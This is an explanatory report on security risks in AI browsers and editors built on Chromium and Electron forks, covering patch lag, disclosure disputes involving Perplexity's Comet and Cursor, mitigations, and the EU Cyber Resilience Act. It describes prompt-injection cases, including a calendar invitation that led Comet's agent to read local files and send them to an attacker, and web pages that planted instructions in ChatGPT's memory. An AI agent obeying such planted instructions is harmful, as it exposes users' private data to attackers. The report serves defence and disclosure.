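A maker can be good at handling flaws in Chromium and bad at handling flaws in its own AI features, or the reverse. LayerX found a flaw that let a hostile web page plant instructions in ChatGPT's memory, which the assistant then used in later conversations. People were at risk in any browser, but especially in Atlas, where they were logged in to ChatGPT by default. An up-to-date copy of Chromium would not have prevented the attack. The prompt injection attack that Brave demonstrated on Comet is similar. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) explains that an agent can carry information from one website to another on the user's behalf, which gets around the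 browser's usual separation between sites.

### The dispute over Comet's interface for local commands

The most dangerous flaws that a fork adds are likely to be in features that can reach outside the browser. An ordinary browser extension can communicate with a program on the user's computer only if someone has installed the program and registered it for that purpose. An AI browser's maker may want its agent to have more direct access, for example to run local tools through the Model Context Protocol.

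In November 2025, SquareX, which sells browser security software, published *Comet's MCP API Allows AI Browsers to Execute Local Commands*. It claimed that a little-documented interface let Comet's built-in extensions run any command on the user's computer without explicit permission. Two of these extensions did not appear in Comet's list of extensions, and users could not turn them off.

The extensions communicated only with Perplexity's own websites, and SquareX had no evidence that Perplexity was misusing the interface. SquareX was concerned that an attacker who broke into one of those websites or extensions might gain control of Comet users' computers. It demonstrated the danger by running ransomware on a test machine.

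Perplexity called the report "entirely false", according to TechRadar's *Perplexity responds to Comet browser vulnerability claims*. The company told Help Net Security that users had to set up local tools themselves and specify the command to run, and that any further command needed their confirmation. It also pointed out that in SquareX's video, a person turned on developer mode and installed the malicious extension by hand.

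SquareX conceded that its demonstration needed these actions but said an attacker could get in by other routes that needed less help from the user. It also said Comet had never asked SquareX's researchers for permission to run the command, and that outside researchers had reproduced the attack.

The companies disagreed about the disclosure too. SquareX said it reported the problem on November 4 and heard nothing before it published on November 19. Perplexity said that it could not open the report and that SquareX ignored its requests for access, according to SecurityWeek's *SquareX and Perplexity Quarrel Over Alleged Comet Browser Vulnerability*.

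After SquareX published, Perplexity turned off the interface in an unannounced update. By November 20 it had confirmed the change, which it made out of an "abundance of caution" in case the publicity inspired new attacks. The update shows that Perplexity could close off the interface quickly, which is a point in its favour. It doesn't prove SquareX right, since a company might disable a safe feature while it investigates.

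Perplexity was right that SquareX had not shown a complete attack on an ordinary user, but SquareX had the better argument about the design. If a website can tell a browser to run local commands, a flaw in that website can endanger every computer with the browser installed. Perplexity claimed that users had to confirm each command. That would be a good answer if it were true in every case, but SquareX's researchers say they saw no confirmation request.

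In Security Buzz's *Hidden API Sparks Fears Over AI Browser Security*, Litty of Menlo Security said that built-in extensions are common in Chromium browsers and not a problem in themselves. But he said nobody should be able to replace one from the browser's extension settings, even in developer mode.

An independent test could have settled much of the dispute. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), an academic survey of AI agents, gave Comet its highest rating for autonomy but found no documented testing by outsiders, though Perplexity does reward people who report flaws. A buyer should ask the maker of any AI browser which built-in parts can run programs or read local files, which websites can send those parts instructions, and whether an administrator can turn them off.

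## Limiting harm and informing users until a fix arrives

Perplexity turned off Comet's interface for local commands soon after SquareX published its report, while the danger of the interface was still in dispute. A maker that is behind on engine fixes can sometimes protect its users by turning off a feature, and employers can take measures too. Some of these measures can prevent an attack on an unpatched engine, while others only reduce what the attacker gains.

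| Measure | Who can take it | Effect on an unpatched engine flaw | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn off the affected feature | Maker | Prevents the attack if nothing else in the product uses the flawed code | Customers lose the feature |
| Open web pages in the user's default browser | Maker | Keeps hostile pages away from the old engine | The agent can't easily work with those pages |
| Keep the sandbox on | Maker | Forces the attacker to find a second flaw | Developers may have to rewrite features that use files directly |
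| Open the agent's pages in a virtual machine | Maker or employer | Contains most attacks, even after a sandbox escape | More memory, slower starts, no ready access to the user's files |
| Limit the agent's accounts and commands | Maker, employer or user | Does not prevent the attack, but reduces the damage | The agent can do less |
| Require a minimum version | Employer | Prevents the attack once a fixed version exists | People with an old version have to stop and update |
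| Allow only approved websites | Employer | Makes it less likely that a hostile page will load | The agent can't research the open web |
| Remove the product | Employer | Ends the exposure | Employees lose the tool |

### What the maker can do

A maker with a working remote switch can turn off a flawed feature long before it could finish merging the fix. Whether this is practical depends on the feature. Few AI products need advanced 3D graphics, so most customers would barely notice losing them for a week. Turning off JavaScript to avoid a V8 flaw would break most websites, so the maker could instead stop the agent from opening outside pages and leave the rest of the product working.

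Moving the agent's pages into a separate process helps mainly in an Electron app that would otherwise display them in its own window. But that process still runs on the user's operating system. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own operating system, so an attacker who gets out of Chromium's sandbox still has to get out of the virtual machine. It doesn't protect what's inside it, though. If the agent signs in to Gmail there, an attacker who takes over the engine can read the mail. The maker can limit this by deleting the machine after each task, but then the user has to log in again each time.

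If an attacker exploits the browser engine, limits on the agent hold only if something outside the engine enforces them. An attacker who can run code in the browser can bypass the agent, so an instruction to the model or a confirmation box may not help. A GitHub access token that can read only one repository stays limited to that repository even if an attacker steals it, because GitHub enforces the limit.

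### What an employer can do

A minimum version requirement makes people install an available update, but it doesn't shorten the maker's delay in releasing one. In early October 2025, an employer that required the latest version of Cursor would still have had everyone on Chromium 132.

A list of approved websites protects better against engine flaws than against prompt injection. Anyone can hide instructions in a comment on a reputable site, as Brave's researchers did on Reddit, but such sites don't normally let commenters add scripts. An attacker who wants to exploit V8 therefore usually has to compromise an approved site or get the agent to leave it. The list gives less protection against flaws in image code, because many sites let strangers upload pictures.

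Removing the product is the only measure in the table that needs nothing from its maker and leaves no old engine running. It makes sense when attackers are exploiting a flaw that web content can reach and the maker won't give a date for the fix. An employer should choose a replacement tool in advance, or managers will be reluctant to remove the old one in an emergency.

### What good handling of reports requires

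Customers can choose among these measures only if they know about the problem, and the maker often learns of it from an outside researcher. To receive these reports, the maker needs a contact address that a person monitors and a reporting policy that covers flaws inherited from the original software. To keep customers informed, it needs to publish its engine versions, security advisories and a promised time to fix.

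The scope of bug bounty programs causes much of the trouble. A company may reasonably refuse to pay a reward for reporting a missing Chromium fix, since Chromium's developers have already found and repaired the flaw. But it should still accept the report and ship the fix. Cursor's reply to OX Security about "self-DOS" confused these two decisions.

An advisory should name the flaw, the affected versions and the first fixed version, and tell customers what to do until they can update. Makers sometimes delay an advisory to avoid helping attackers. This is a good reason to delay when only one researcher knows about a flaw in the maker's own code, but it doesn't justify delay for an inherited flaw, because anyone can already read the upstream fix.

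A company should count its promised time to fix from the upstream release if it inherited the flaw, and from the report if it introduced the flaw itself. Brave's record suggests that a browser maker can promise an emergency engine fix within two or three days. The maker of an Electron app must also wait for Electron's release, so it could promise a fix within a few days of that release instead. A promise to acknowledge reports quickly is also useful, but it doesn't commit the company to fixing anything.

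### Two reports about the makers' own code

Two recent cases show how AI companies have handled reports of serious security flaws. Both flaws were in the maker's own additions, so neither case measures patch lag. Both researchers work for companies that sell AI security products, and they published these cases partly because the cases were striking, so other reports may have gone more smoothly.

| Event | Perplexity's Comet | Cursor |
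|---|---|---|
| Researchers report the flaw | October 22, 2025 | December 15, 2025 |
| The maker first replies | December 4 (day 43) | January 15, 2026 (day 31) |
| The maker first changes the code | January 23, 2026 (day 93) | July 13, according to a spokesperson (day 210) |
| Someone confirms a complete fix | February 13 (day 114), Zenity | August, Cursor |
| Researchers publish | March 3 (day 132) | July 14 (day 211) |

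Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* (2026) describes the Comet flaw, which allowed a form of prompt injection. An attacker could hide instructions in a calendar invitation, and when the user asked Comet to accept the meeting, the agent would read private files on the user's computer and send their contents to the attacker.

Bugcrowd, which handles vulnerability reports for companies, raised the report to its highest priority on November 21. Perplexity contacted the researchers two weeks later and said it was already working on a fix. The first fix arrived three days after Zenity's original 90-day deadline for publishing. Zenity tested it and found that the agent could still reach the files using an address in a different form. Perplexity started on a second fix the same day and delivered it 15 days later. Zenity had extended its deadline to 120 days, and it announced the flaw on March 3, after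 the flaw had been fixed (Zenity, 2026).

The second fix prevents the agent from opening local files through the browser's address system, whatever its instructions, although the user still can. Perplexity also made the agent ask for confirmation more often before sensitive actions. Zenity rightly considers the block on local files stronger, because a model that an attacker has misled may also fail to ask when it should. The failure of the first fix suggests that letting an agent open only ordinary web addresses is safer than blocking dangerous ones individually.

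Nearly four months is a long time to leave a critical flaw open, especially since Perplexity eventually fixed it by restricting the agent, which it might have been able to do much earlier as a temporary measure. But the company accepted the report, let the researchers test both fixes, and corrected the first one quickly.

### Seven months with Cursor

Mindgard, which sells security testing for AI systems, found that opening a folder in Cursor on Windows could run a malicious program inside it. The program only needed to have the same name as Git, the tool developers use to track code changes. Cursor ran it without asking and kept running it while the folder was open. Mindgard's founder told The Hacker News (2026) that VS Code doesn't behave this way and that Cursor introduced the problem after forking it.

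Cursor promises on its security page to acknowledge reports within five business days. Mindgard got its first reply after a month, once it had asked publicly on LinkedIn for a contact. According to Mindgard's *Cursor 0day* (2026), Cursor's head of security explained that an automated system had failed to invite the researchers to its private bug bounty programme on HackerOne. They resubmitted the report there, and it was rejected the next day as out of scope. After they objected, HackerOne reproduced the flaw, reopened the report and passed it to Cursor. Mindgard asked for updates in February, March and April but heard nothing from Cursor.

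Cursor handled another company's report properly in the same period. It fixed the flaw, which also involved Git, and published an advisory in February. As of July 15, The Hacker News had found 33 advisories from Cursor, but none for the flaw Mindgard reported.

Mindgard published the details on July 14 and described the flaw as unfixed. But it had last tested the flaw on April 30, in version 3.2.16, and Cursor had released version 3.11 on July 10. A Cursor spokesperson told reporters that the company had addressed the flaw on July 13. Mindgard had good reason to lose patience, but it should have tested the current version before publishing.

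Cursor's statement, *Addressing the recent Mindgard report* (2026), made the situation less clear. The company admitted that it had been slow to reply but did not mention a fix. It said that customers decide which code, prompts and "external content" they bring into the editor, and that its reward programme generally excludes flaws that depend on malicious input already being there. It recommended Workspace Trust, the restricted mode for unfamiliar folders.

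This argument is partly right, because developers who run a stranger's project take a risk that no editor can remove. But opening a folder to read the code is a much smaller decision than running it, and Cursor had made the two equivalent. Cursor's reasoning could also exclude most engine flaws, because a hostile web page is external content too.

Workspace Trust was a weak substitute for a fix because it turns off Cursor's AI features. Neither Mindgard nor The Hacker News had established whether it took effect before Cursor looked for Git. In GitHub's Copilot command-line tool, which had a similar flaw, the malicious program ran before the tool asked whether to trust the folder. Mindgard suggested safer measures. Administrators could use Windows policies to block programs named Git in the folders where developers keep projects, and individuals could open unfamiliar code in a disposable virtual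 machine.

Cursor updated its statement in August. The editor now finds Git for itself and refuses any copy inside the open folder, which fixes the flaw there, and customers should use version 3.13.25 or later. The statement doesn't cover Cursor's separate command-line tool, where the security company Cymulate had reported the same kind of flaw. Cursor closed that report after eight days without treating it as a vulnerability.

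The missing advisory was a practical problem for customers. In *Request for official public advisory or changelog entry* (2026), one customer wrote that their security team had paused using Cursor and would not accept press reports as proof of a fix. The customer's own test suggested that the flaw was gone, but they had no official version number to cite. In the same source, Cursor staff later confirmed the change and said they would work on how they communicate such problems.

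Outsiders supplied some of the missing information. The security company VulnCheck, not Cursor, provided MITRE's *CVE-2026-63093* (2026), the public record for the flaw. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-63093* (2026), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, dates the record to July 17. The record gives the flaw a severity score of 8.8.

Other companies responded no better to similar reports. By early June, according to The Hacker News, GitHub had paid a reward for the flaw in its tool but rated it low, Google had accepted a report about Gemini's command-line tool without releasing a patch, and OpenAI had rejected one about the Codex app. Cursor's view of scope was therefore fairly common, but its long silence after HackerOne reproduced the flaw is harder to excuse.

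### How the EU Cyber Resilience Act treats a fork

European law is beginning to require some of what these customers asked for. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), known as the Cyber Resilience Act, sets security duties for companies that supply software or connected devices in the EU. Since September 11, 2026, these companies have had to report exploited flaws, including those in products already on the market. Jones Day (2026), a law firm, notes that most other duties apply from December 11, 2027.

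The EU's legal database marks the Act as changed since its adoption, but the reporting duty began on schedule. The European Commission published non-binding guidance on July 27, 2026. The guidance changes no dates, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026).

Under the Act, the *manufacturer* is whoever develops a product, or has it developed, and markets it under their own name, even for free. A company that sells a fork in the EU is therefore responsible for the whole product, including the parts it copied. According to Addleshaw Goddard, another law firm, the Commission's final guidance applies the same rule to anyone who assembles components into a new product under their own name.

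The people who wrote the copied code usually have much lighter duties. A draft of the European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026) gives the example of a free, open-source library whose publisher doesn't make money from it. The publisher isn't the library's manufacturer under the Act, but a company that builds the library into a commercial product has to check it carefully. Electron seems to fit this description. A volunteer fork such as VSCodium may not have a manufacturer's duties either, but a company that sells subscriptions to an AI editor does have them.

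### The duty to fix inherited flaws

From December 2027, manufacturers will have to exercise "due diligence" when they add outside components. The Act suggests checking whether a component receives regular security updates and whether it appears in public vulnerability databases. A manufacturer that finds a flaw in a component such as Chromium must report it to the component's maintainers, fix it in its own product, and share any fix it has written.

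According to the text reproduced on cyberresilienceact.eu, the Act's annex requires manufacturers to distribute available security updates "without delay", normally free of charge, with messages explaining what users should do. It doesn't specify a number of days. A manufacturer that ships Chromium fixes two days after Google should face little legal risk, but Cursor's seven months on one Chromium version in 2025 would be very hard to defend.

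Products must also have no known exploitable flaws when they go on sale. The Act defines an exploitable flaw as one that an attacker could effectively use "under practical operational conditions". A maker could therefore argue that an unpatched flaw isn't exploitable because outside content can't reach the flawed code in its product. It should keep evidence for this, since the Act requires makers to document a risk assessment and keep it up to date.

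A new feature can undermine the argument, because the Act may treat an updated product as a new one that needs a fresh assessment if the update changes the product's purpose or increases its security risk in a way the maker had not foreseen. Adding a web-browsing agent to a chat app would probably qualify, so the maker should update the engine before launching the feature. A company also can't avoid these duties for long by calling its product a beta, because the exception for unfinished software lasts only as long as testing requires.

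Manufacturers must handle flaws for at least five years, unless people can be expected to use the product for less time. They must also tell buyers the month and year when support ends. They may support only the latest version if customers can move to it without extra cost. An Electron release line currently gets about 24 weeks of fixes, so an app with five years of support needs at least ten engine upgrades. If Electron's maintainers halve the 24 weeks, the app will need at least 21 upgrades.

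OpenAI launched and withdrew Atlas before these duties applied. A company that withdrew a browser first sold in 2028 could still owe its users security fixes, although it might argue that it had expected them to use the browser only briefly. It would be safer to budget for several years of maintenance before the launch.

### The duty to report attacks

A manufacturer that learns of an exploited flaw in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of the release of a fix or workaround. All three go through a single online platform to a national response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The manufacturer must also tell affected users about the flaw and, where necessary, how to protect themselves. If it doesn't tell them in time, the response team may do so.

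Many exploited Chromium flaws will not trigger this duty for a fork. Addleshaw Goddard reports that under the Commission's guidance, a manufacturer has to report an exploited flaw in a component only if attackers have exploited it in that manufacturer's own product. When attackers used CVE-2026-125350 against Chrome in November, the maker of an AI browser with the same flaw did not have to file a report unless it knew of an attack on its own browser. This rule avoids hundreds of duplicate reports about one Chromium flaw, but customers can't assume their product is safe because no report was filed.

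The 24 hours start when the manufacturer becomes aware of the attack, which the Commission interprets as being reasonably certain of it after an initial assessment. The reporting platform does not yet record that moment for exploited flaws, according to cyberresilienceact.eu, so a company should keep its own record of when each report arrived and what its staff concluded. That record could reflect badly on a company that leaves a report unanswered for a month, as happened with Mindgard's.

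Manufacturers must also report severe security incidents on a similar timetable, with a final report due within a month of the 72-hour notice. Severe incidents include those that put malicious code into a product or onto a user's systems. The attack on Cursor's extension cache in October 2026 appears to meet this definition, even though it did not involve a Chromium flaw.

Some of the Act's smaller provisions would have helped in the cases above. Manufacturers will need a contact point that doesn't rely only on automated tools. Where technically feasible, they should also ship security updates separately from new features, as Brave already does with some Chromium updates. The Act also points to an EU directive on defective products, under which a company may have to pay for damage caused by a lack of security updates, even if nobody proves negligence.
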